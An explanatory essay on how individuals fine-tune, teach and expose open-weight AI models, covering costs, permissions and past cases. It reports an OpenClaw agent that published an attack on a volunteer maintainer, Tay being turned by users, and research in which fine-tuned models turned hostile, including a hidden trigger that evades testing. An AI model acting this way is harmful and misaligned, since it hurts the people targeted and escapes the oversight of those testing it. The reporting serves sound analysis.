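# Training and teaching advanced AI without permission: what individuals may do, and how it could be governed

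## What does it mean to train, teach or expose an AI system, and whose permission could be needed?

Training an AI system means using a computer to set or change the numbers, called weights, that determine how the system behaves. A few companies do the first and most expensive part of this in large data centres. Some then publish the finished weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further, teach it through daily use or connect it to the internet, often without asking anyone. Whether individuals may do so, and whether anyone could stop them, depends on what they do and whose permission they might need.

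Ruth, an imaginary caseworker at a housing charity, writes letters to landlords on behalf of tenants. One weekend she downloads Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion weights that Meta publishes, from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. She trains it on 600 letters she has written, so that its drafts sound like hers. She then installs OpenClaw, a program that turns a model into an assistant that can act on a computer, and sets it to keep notes on her cases. Finally, she gives it access to her email account and a web browser, and by Monday it is answering landlords.

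People have already done each part of this. In *Fine-tuning an LLM to write docs like it's 1995*, Ferri Benedetti (2026) describes training Llama and Qwen models on old Microsoft manuals in about a day for about $50. The blogger rkoch, who is not an engineer, describes in *Harnessing "Sally"* how he put OpenClaw on a Mac mini in a home office and loaded it with hundreds of pages of notes and a record of investigative cases. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and adapt models on their own machines, and counted 61,408 commenters between March 2023 and January 2025. Many of them may only run models, not train them. In the threads the researchers read closely, members wanted privacy, a tool that no company could change while they relied on it, freedom from refusals and a chance to experiment.

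### Which activities change the weights

Meta had done the pretraining before Ruth arrived. In this first stage, a program feeds a model enormous amounts of text, and the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The program compares each prediction with the real token and, after each error, adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but has not yet been trained to answer questions.

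Fine-tuning runs much the same procedure on far fewer examples. Ruth's program gives the model a request, such as a letter about damp, compares its prediction with what she wrote, and adjusts the model. Like Ferri Benedetti, she uses a shortcut called a low-rank adapter, which trains a small extra file and leaves the downloaded weights unchanged. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapter supplies two thin tables, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA instead of W. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. For the same table, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin tables, and a setting Ferri Benedetti used) holds 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072. Deleting the file restores the original model. But while the adapter is in use, it changes the numbers that determine the output, so a rule about altering models would make little sense if it exempted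 adapters.

Reinforcement learning also changes a model's weights, but the model has no finished answers to copy. It produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

Distillation trains a model on examples from a stronger one. If Ruth had kept too few letters, she could have had a better model write a thousand more and trained hers on those. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. Because distillation needs an existing "teacher" model, it cannot directly extend the most advanced capabilities, but it can spread them. The teacher doesn't have to be a model that anyone can download.

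Ruth also teaches her assistant without changing its weights. A prompt is text that the model receives along with a request, and an instruction in it ("always cite the tenancy agreement") works only while it stays there. A stored memory makes such instructions last. The agent writes notes to a file, searches them when a similar case comes up and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. In *Clawdbot*, a talk on the program he later renamed OpenClaw, Steinberger describes its memory as plain files on the user's laptop.

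Notes can do much of what people expect from training. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, four times each, and kept the model's weights fixed. After each attempt, the agent could write a short rule for next time. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without a memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct solution after each failure. The researchers work for the company whose memory product they tested, and part of the gain is recall because the agent repeated the same tasks. More important for Ruth, two different models each did better when they read notes the other had built up, so she could replace Llama next year and keep most of what she had taught it.

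Some researchers think this is the better way for an agent to keep learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that repeated fine-tuning is expensive, hard to undo, and risks weakening the model's general abilities. It also warns that a growing store of notes can fill with irrelevant or misleading ones.

Users can move from teaching a model to training it without noticing if the system updates the model's weights from ordinary conversation, including complaints. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. A separate judging model checks the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. It scores the message several times as +1, 0 or −1, and the majority score becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. If the message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judging model condenses it into a hint.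 The original model then answers again with the hint, and training moves its unaided answers closer to the hinted ones, a form of distillation. In tests with simulated users from several professions, the model came to match each user's preferences within around ten sessions. These tests are not evidence of what people do at home, where most assistants keep notes and leave the weights unchanged.

Exposure means letting a system meet people, data or the internet in a way that can change its behaviour or affect others. Ruth exposes hers when she hands over the email account. The model's weights don't change, but a landlord's reply can enter the agent's notes and shape its letters to other landlords. Exposure also depends on the software around the model. TweakTown's *OpenClaw* compares this software to a steering wheel and the model to the rest of the car. Researchers call the combination an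 AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal with little supervision.

### Open models, compute and the chain of developers

Ruth could do all this in private because Llama is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model such as Anthropic's Claude runs on machines its developer controls. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts after finding misuse that could have supported biological weapons development. Several degrees of access lie between these extremes. For example, OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its own service, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The customer supplies the examples and OpenAI keeps the weights, so outsiders can train a closed model as long as the company allows it.

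Once a copy leaves the developer's machines, that condition no longer holds. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against releasing the most capable models for download, a developer can no longer monitor or limit the use of a downloaded copy, revoke access to it, update its safeguards or shut it down. Whoever holds the copy can fine-tune it, build it into an agent and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Hugging Face can take a model off its site, which stops casual users, but it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

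In this example, Meta is the upstream developer and Ruth is a downstream developer, someone who modifies a model that another party trained. If she uploads her adapter and a stranger builds on it, the stranger becomes another downstream developer in the chain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes such chains as common and hard to trace, with many rounds of modification and redistribution, often across borders. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) estimates that there are thousands of downstream developers, including individuals, and notes that Hugging Face alone hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

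It is hard to say who counts as a downstream developer. Williams and colleagues include anyone who changes a model "externally" through the software around it, and their examples of modification extend to prompting. They exclude people who use a model as it comes. On that definition, Ruth became a downstream developer when she gave Llama tools, and would have been one even without the fine-tuning. A person who writes a long, careful prompt might be one too. Williams and colleagues deliberately chose a broad definition and expect lawmakers to narrow it.

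One way to narrow it is by compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per weight per token. Ferri Benedetti's largest run put 192,456 passages of up to about 512 tokens each, or at most about 98.5 million tokens, through a model of about seven billion weights. That comes to 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (9.85 × 10⁷), or roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and somewhat less in practice because an adapter leaves most weights frozen. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Such a threshold would not cover half of what Ruth did, because writing notes to a file and giving an agent access to an email account use no training compute.

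### Five kinds of permission

Did Ruth have permission? That depends on whom one asks, and at least five parties could claim a say.

The state could require approval in advance, as it does for driving a car. It can also regulate parts of an activity without requiring a licence. For example, Williams and colleagues note that the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, covers personal data that a developer uses for fine-tuning. Ruth has not asked any public authority for permission. Whether she needed to depends on legal definitions, such as who counts as a "provider" of a model.

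Her employer has a more immediate claim. She wrote the letters at work, about the charity's cases, and she now lets a machine write in the charity's name without having told her manager. In a university or hospital she might also have needed approval from an ethics board, which reviews research on people before it begins, but as a caseworker with a weekend project she has no such board to apply to.

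Ruth most clearly has permission from the model's owner, Meta. She accepted Llama's licence on Hugging Face before she started, as a fine-tuning tutorial from the cloud company OVHcloud reminds readers to do. This kind of licence gives permission to anyone who agrees to its fixed conditions, and Meta has formed no view of her project. The conditions still bind her, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes Llama's as restrictive enough that the model is not usually considered open source. If she had distilled from a closed model, that company's terms of service would also have applied.

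Permission could also be needed from the sources of the data. Ruth wrote the letters, but the charity may own them, and they contain tenants' names, debts and illnesses. Ferri Benedetti faced a simpler version of the problem, since his manuals were out of print and described software. He states that his project is non-commercial, that Microsoft has not endorsed it, and that he distributes neither the training data nor the adapters. Those limits are sensible, but they are not permission to use the material. The case records that rkoch gave to an agent raise a harder issue, because such records usually concern other people and may belong to an employer, whatever claim their author has to them.

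The last group is the people affected, who only partly overlap with the sources of the data. A landlord who appears in none of the 600 letters may receive a false accusation from Ruth's agent, and a tenant may lose a home because of a missed deadline. TweakTown advises readers to keep OpenClaw off any machine that holds sensitive information about themselves, which protects the machine's owner. The tenants cannot take an equivalent precaution because they do not know that the agent exists.

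Ruth holds a valid licence, but she has no permission from her employer, her claim to the data is doubtful, and she has asked none of the people who bear the consequences. Getting one permission would not give her the others. If her manager approved the whole project, the tenants would still have had no say, and she might be in breach of Meta's terms even if every tenant agreed. Institutional permission is approval from a body with authority over the work, such as a state, employer, ethics board or model owner. The tenants have no such authority, though morally their claim may be the strongest.

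The need for permission also does not depend on whether a model's weights change. An adapter that gives a model Ruth's prose style and never leaves her laptop affects almost nobody, at least if the letters used to train it are harmless. Giving an agent with an email account a text file of tenants' debts involves no training, but it can hurt people. A law covering only training would apply to the adapter but not to the agent.

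Ruth's case therefore raises two questions. The first is whether she is entitled to do what she did, so that anyone who wants to stop her must give her a reason, or whether she must give one to the people her agent writes about. The second is what a workable rule would look like if some of what she did should need permission. The rule would have to apply to an act that somebody other than Ruth can observe, put the duty on a party able to carry it out, and leave out the many people whose experiments never affect anyone else.

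## How much can one person do with their own money and hardware?

Ruth spent a weekend on her project, but the training took up very little of it. If each of her 600 letters is about 500 tokens long and her program goes through the set three times, the model trains on 900,000 tokens, which a rented data-centre chip can process in under two minutes. The same chip would need thousands of years for one of the largest training runs. What one person can do between those extremes depends partly on money, but much more on what others have already trained and published.

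### What an hour on a good chip buys

The rule of six operations per weight per token can be written as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of training tokens. When a token passes through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each weight should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, which makes six in total. The rule slightly undercounts when passages are long, but it is accurate enough for a budget.

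The time depends on the chip. Nvidia rates its H100 at almost 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format that most training uses. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is that 4 × 10¹⁴ of those operations are useful. For the price, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures from mid-October: $2.74 an hour in completed rentals and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At the lower price, three very different jobs work out like this:

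| Job | Compute | Time on one H100 | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 20 minutes | $0.91 |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens | 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 83 hours | $228 |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 years | $190 million |

A real project costs more than its final run, since people train several versions and pay for the machine while they fix mistakes. By the same calculation, Ferri Benedetti's largest run on old Microsoft manuals needed less than three hours of an H100, or about $8, but his whole project cost about $50, which a hobbyist can still afford.

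Training a small model from scratch has become affordable too. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 at $25,000 to $50,000. GPT-2 was only about 50% larger than the model in the table's second row. But few people would want a model that small, because much better ones are free. Meta trained Ruth's Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That much training would take 57 years on one H100 and cost about $1.4 million in rent. Ruth downloaded the trained model and added two minutes of her own training.

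Renting chips became more expensive during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, when no chips were left to rent on demand. H100 rents were later 35% above their January level, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In late November one supplier, Spheron (2026), quoted $2.65 an hour, or $2.20 at its "spot" rate. These changes add pennies to Ruth's bill but matter to someone who wants thousands of hours.

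### Fitting the job into memory

The table covers only arithmetic, but memory is often the tighter limit. Ordinary fine-tuning stores each weight along with its next correction and running averages of earlier corrections. That takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, and a standard H100 has 80 gigabytes. Ruth's adapter avoids this problem by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer numbers.

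The program loads the downloaded weights and freezes them, then adds two thin tables, A and B, beside each table W. A starts with small random numbers and B with zeros, so the product BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

When a list of 4,096 numbers, x, reaches a table of that width, W, the program computes Wx as usual. It also multiplies x by A, which at rank 16 reduces the list to 16 numbers, and then by B, which expands those 16 back to 4,096. It adds this second list to Wx, usually after multiplying it by a fixed scaling factor. The program then corrects the model's errors as in any fine-tuning, but adjusts only the numbers in A and B.

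A rank of 16 across all the main tables in Llama 3.1 8B gives about 42 million trainable numbers, or half a per cent of the model. At 16 bytes each, they take up less than 0.7 gigabytes. The frozen weights need another 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 4 gigabytes if the program rounds them to four bits each (quantisation).

LoRA saves less time than memory. The program still has to run every token through the frozen weights and pass the error back through them. It skips only working out a correction for each frozen weight, so it does about four operations per weight for each token instead of about six.

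The memory saving matters more, because it lets the job run on a gaming card. *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)*, a price tracker that earns commission on its links, listed a 24-gigabyte RTX 3090 at $0.17 an hour on 3 December 2026. If that card runs at 3 × 10¹³ useful FLOP per second, less than a tenth of the H100's assumed speed, the job that takes the H100 20 minutes would take about four and a half hours and cost 76 cents. Many people already own such a card and would pay only for the electricity.

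The restriction to 16 numbers suits a change of tone or format, such as making drafts sound like Ruth, better than it suits teaching a large body of new facts. A higher rank helps with new facts but takes more memory. Training on 600 letters also won't make an 8-billion-parameter model much more able. Fine-tuning on this scale mostly redirects abilities that the model gained in pretraining, so which model a person can start from matters a great deal.

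### What runs at home

The best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that in mid-July 2026, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored higher. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked highest among the models that anyone could already download.

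But Ruth can't run any of these on a laptop. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Even the lighter version of Inkling, the largest open-weight release from a Western company, has 276 billion parameters and would need about 138 gigabytes at that precision. As the Atlantic Council explains, personal machines run a second tier of smaller models, often distilled from the flagships and then quantised.

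That tier is growing as hardware improves. In May 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia presented a chip called RTX Spark with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, and manufacturers announced more than thirty laptops with it for the autumn. The Atlantic Council expects these laptops to run models of roughly 120 billion parameters without an internet connection. A model that size would fit in memory, since 120 billion parameters at four bits each take 60 gigabytes. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model would need almost two terabytes, so the laptop's owner would have to train an adapter instead, which would take a long time.

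For an individual, the relevant lag is the time it takes a flagship model's abilities to reach a model small enough to run at home.

### How fast capable models are shrinking

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured how quickly the model size needed to reach a given score has fallen. He downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six tests, which cover mathematics, graduate-level science, following instructions and other skills. He dated each model by when its maker first uploaded a configuration file. For a given date and score, he took all the models that had beaten the score by then and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. By this measure, the size needed to score 35% dropped about tenfold in a year. He found declines at every score he tried, from 30% to 50%, and similar trends on the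 individual tests.

Those scores are modest, though the best model on the leaderboard had only 52%. Puri accessed his web sources in May 2025, so the year in question probably ended about then. He acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, which would make small models look better than they are. His measure also depends on what people upload. If hundreds of hobbyists post variants of one good small model, the typical size falls even though only one model has improved. Models that reach a given score are almost certainly getting smaller, but tenfold a year is probably the upper end of the rate.

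The flagship K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 23 times the 120 billion that fit on a new laptop. At that upper end of tenfold a year, it would take roughly 16 months for a model with K3's abilities to shrink that much (log₁₀ 23.3 ≈ 1.37 years). The wait could be much longer, because nobody has shown that the most difficult abilities can be fitted into smaller models as quickly as the ability to score 35% on a leaderboard.

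Puri also estimated how much compute someone would need to repeat known campaigns of fraud and manipulation with models of under 30 billion parameters. The campaigns included the 2015 email fraud that cost the network company Ubiquiti more than $46 million, and a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. He also included the DeepNude app, which made fake nude images from photographs, and telephone fraud with cloned voices. He broke each campaign into pieces of text, images or audio and measured the compute needed to generate such pieces on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. He then ran simulations that varied the model's size and the number and length of the messages, and widened the resulting range by a factor of ten in both directions.

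One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle much of that range. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost only thousands of dollars on eBay, exceeded his upper estimate for every campaign. A rough calculation supports him. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 100,000 posts of 100 tokens from a 30-billion-parameter model need 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is close to the compute for the 20-minute fine-tuning job, although chips work less efficiently when they generate text.

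The further claim that ordinary business and academic uses all need more compute than these campaigns looks wrong. Puri estimates that a day of transcription at a 20-seat call centre takes 10 to 100 trillion operations. At two operations per parameter per token, even the smallest botnet in his simulations takes about 10,000 trillion (50,000 posts of 50 tokens each from a two-billion-parameter model).

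These crimes also require more than compute. The Ubiquiti simulation assumes that the fraudster already controls company email accounts, and the botnet would need thousands of accounts that the platform has not shut down. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns, though he cites an experiment in which seven-billion-parameter models were more politically persuasive than a human control group. His estimates do show that a shortage of chips would not stop someone attempting these crimes.

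### Whether the largest models keep their lead

Gundlach and colleagues make a bolder prediction. They argue that "meek" models, which someone trains or runs on a small fixed budget, will come close to the best models in the world, because extra compute buys less and less. Their argument starts from a formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

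No amount of compute can reduce the 1.7, and doubling C reduces the rest by only about 10%.

They then compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends the same $1,000 every year. Each year, better chips give her 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective, so her effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The other developer gets the same improvements but also multiplies spending by 3.57 every year, so effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

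With these numbers, the gap in loss grows from zero to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then narrows. By year ten the big spender is paying 336,000 times as much, or $336 million, for a lead of 0.09. By year fifteen the lead is about 0.03 (arithmetic from the paper's formula). The timing depends heavily on the exponent, which describes how loss responds to compute. With an older estimate of the exponent, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

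People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year, based on the slowest decline they found in the price of using AI. Eventually that budget is enough to use the best existing model, provided somebody offers access to it.

The most doubtful assumption is that both developers benefit from the same progress. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, so an amateur may learn of them late or never. Renters did not get the steady gain from hardware in 2026 either. H100 rents rose that year, and rents for the newer B200 rose 120%, according to Andreessen Horowitz's figures. Someone who buys a chip avoids paying rent but still faces the shortage that raised rents.

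A small gap in loss can also mean a large gap in usefulness. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 95%. If a task has 50 steps and every step must succeed, the first model finishes it 61% of the time and the second 8%. When Gundlach and colleagues extend their model to such tasks, they find that the bigger spender stays ahead for longer as the number of steps grows.

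They acknowledge other weaknesses. The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from reinforcement learning or from data generated by other models. In contests, where an opponent looks for the other side's weakest points, a slight advantage may decide the outcome. Their evidence from real models is also mixed. Cheap commercial models did converge with the best ones on a standard test, but when the researchers sorted open models by size, the gap stayed constant or widened.

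I would not rely on the prediction that the lead will vanish, but an individual doesn't need it to. If a model on Ruth's laptop matches a frontier model from two years earlier, she can do whatever people did with that model then, however far ahead the frontier has moved. The size of the lead matters more to someone defending against an attacker with a better model.

### Letting an agent do the training

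Training a model used to require someone who could write the program, but coding agents now do much of that work. Given access to a rented machine, an agent can put Ruth's letters into the right format, install the software, and write and start the training script. If the run crashes, the agent can read the error message and try again. These steps all involve editing files and typing commands, which coding agents do well.

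An agent can also search for better settings overnight. Twenty versions of the 20-minute run, each with a different rank or learning rate (the size of each adjustment), take under seven hours and cost about $18. Twenty attempts at the 83-hour run would take 69 days on one chip and cost almost $4,600. Agents therefore help most with fine-tuning, where a failed run wastes little time or money.

It is harder to know whether any of the twenty versions is good, so agents have made it much easier to produce a fine-tuned model but only somewhat easier to produce a trustworthy one. If the agent judges the versions on the letters it used for training, it may choose the one that memorised them best. Ruth should keep perhaps 60 letters out of the training, have each version draft replies to the same requests, and compare the drafts with what she wrote. A beginner who doesn't know to ask for this could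 receive a confident report on a bad model.

### What stays out of reach

No individual is going to train a frontier model at home. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold US policy has used, takes 69 million H100-hours. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,000 chips networked to work as one machine. Money alone might not be enough, since SemiAnalysis described buyers in early 2026 who could not find chips to rent at any listed price. Pooling thousands of home computers would avoid the rental market but create other technical problems.

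The largest open models are too large for home hardware, but a determined person could rent enough hardware to use one for a few hours. Just holding K3's 1.4 terabytes in memory takes at least 18 H100s, and using the model takes more memory. At October's price, 18 H100s would cost about $50 an hour, or more than $430,000 for a full year.

Large-scale reinforcement learning is similarly expensive, because the model must generate many long attempts before training can reward the good ones. An amateur can do this for a narrow task whose results can be checked automatically, but not across all of programming and mathematics. Companies also learn from failed experiments they never publish, and an individual with the finished weights gets none of that knowledge.

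Individuals therefore depend on companies that choose to publish their models. People can keep the models they have already downloaded, but they cannot produce the next generation, and companies can change which models they release. Alibaba kept its flagship Max models closed from late 2025 but continued to release smaller ones. In July 2026, days after President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai, the company announced that its next flagship would be open.

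## What has gone right and wrong when individuals trained or taught AI systems?

Nobody keeps a register of what people do with the models they download. Most of the known cases became public because they went badly or were strange enough to interest journalists, so they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. They are more useful for identifying the step where the trouble began.

### Tay, taught by strangers

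On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot built to chat like a young American and to learn from the people it talked to. Within hours, some users got it to praise Hitler and insult women. Some used a feature that made Tay repeat whatever they typed, but it also produced offensive replies of its own. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and wrote that his colleagues had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

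Microsoft did not publish enough detail to show how much Tay had learned from its users and how much it was copying them, though the difference hardly mattered to the people it insulted. Microsoft had authorised the launch, and Twitter users did not need permission to send Tay a message. Any landlord who emails Ruth's agent could influence it in the same way.

### Two copies of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. But OpenAI had described its method in a paper, and others set out to repeat the work.

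Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had trained a copy of GPT-2 and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI staff and others. In an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he wrote that GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous, but that researchers might one day need to withhold a model that was. He did not want to set the precedent that somebody would always undercut them. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original, so little was lost by withholding it.

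Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their copy in August. They estimated that training cost about $50,000. They argued that other people could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

Both projects relied on chips that Google lent them for free through a programme for researchers. They did not need OpenAI's permission, so Google was the one company that could easily have said no.

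OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November and reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already released. As far as anyone could tell, Gokaslan and Cohen had done no harm. This doesn't refute Leahy's argument, which was about later and more capable models. He later co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who trained large models and gave them away.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning one of those models, GPT-J. He used posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist and misogynist abuse is routine. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, put the training data at 134.5 million posts over three and a half years.

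Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ as if they were people. According to The Gradient (2022), the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, about half of them within 24 hours. Users were confused at first but soon suspected a bot because posts were appearing so quickly all over the board. On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the experiment and put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

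He had contacted Hugging Face beforehand. The company had not yet finished a feature for restricting access, and Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later said it probably should have asked him to wait. After complaints, Hugging Face limited access and then disabled it. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said that the experiment would never have passed an ethics board. Two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated an open letter, *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan* (2022), which 360 people had signed by 5 July. Liang and Reich accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but they objected to Kilcher letting the model post on a public board without identifying it as a bot.

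The people who assembled the data had no say in this use of it. *Automated Trolling* traces the posts to *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, a dataset that Antonis Papasavva and colleagues published in 2020. Papasavva signed the open letter, but he could no longer withhold the data.

Kilcher called the project a prank and challenged his critics to name one concrete harm. Some commentators thought the reaction was excessive, and Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* described a mass condemnation of one independent researcher as "pitchfork behaviour". Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's account and later signed the letter, replied that a few days without documented harm prove little. The download saves other people most of the work of building a hate-speech bot, and they might use it much later. Nobody identified a victim at the time, but it would be hard to find one on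 an anonymous board.

Kilcher also claimed as a research result that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov pointed out that all these models do worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. A model that had merely lost some learned misconceptions, and so answered more randomly, would therefore score higher too.

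### OpenClaw, Moltbook and an attack on a volunteer

Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw, the program that Ruth installed, in November 2025. He developed it on his own, and by January he was calling it Clawdbot. Anthropic was the first company to object, complaining that the name infringed its trademark. By early March 2026, OpenAI had hired Steinberger, and the code had 247,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Freelancers and small firms used the program to look for customers. Security researchers at Cisco found that an outside developer's add-on secretly sent users' data elsewhere, and the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw's use in state agencies and banks.

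Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment, on 28 January 2026. He said that an AI assistant had written all of its code. Researchers at the security firm Wiz soon found a key in the site's public code that let anyone read and change its database. The key exposed 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz. The same data showed that only 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of almost 90 each. Some of the conversations that made Moltbook famous were also misleading. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* describes a huge amount of activity by humans posing as impressive machines. Meta bought the site in March.

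In February an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. As Willison (2026) recounts, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun had submitted a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in every new contribution, and he had prepared this task for beginners to learn from. The agent's post, which was about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

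In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. It later withdrew the article.

The operator came forward anonymously after six days and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh reports that the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, keep a blog about its work and handle other people's comments itself. One typical instruction was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator claimed not to have ordered the post or read it beforehand. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running.

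Nobody had trained MJ Rathbun to do this. OpenClaw keeps a description of the agent's character in a text file that both the owner and the agent can edit. The operator published a version that described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to back down, and not to be an asshole. It did not mention attacking anyone, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

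Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are his own estimates, based on the agent's public activity and an account he can't verify. Whichever explanation is right, two of the operator's choices mattered. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's data but not other people's. The agent also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

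### When training has unintended effects

Someone either gave MJ Rathbun a combative character or allowed it to acquire one. Fine-tuning can also produce a malicious character that nobody wrote. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were hostile to people or human interests, and in some it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no hostile answers.

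The researchers trained other models for comparison. One learned from 6,000 examples of secure code and behaved normally. Another learned from the same flawed code, but in its examples the user had requested flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model also behaved normally. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving the user. A third model, trained to accept harmful requests, obeyed them far more often but gave few hostile answers to the open questions.

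A variant of the experiment is more worrying for anyone who tests a model at home. The researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and almost none otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have approved it.

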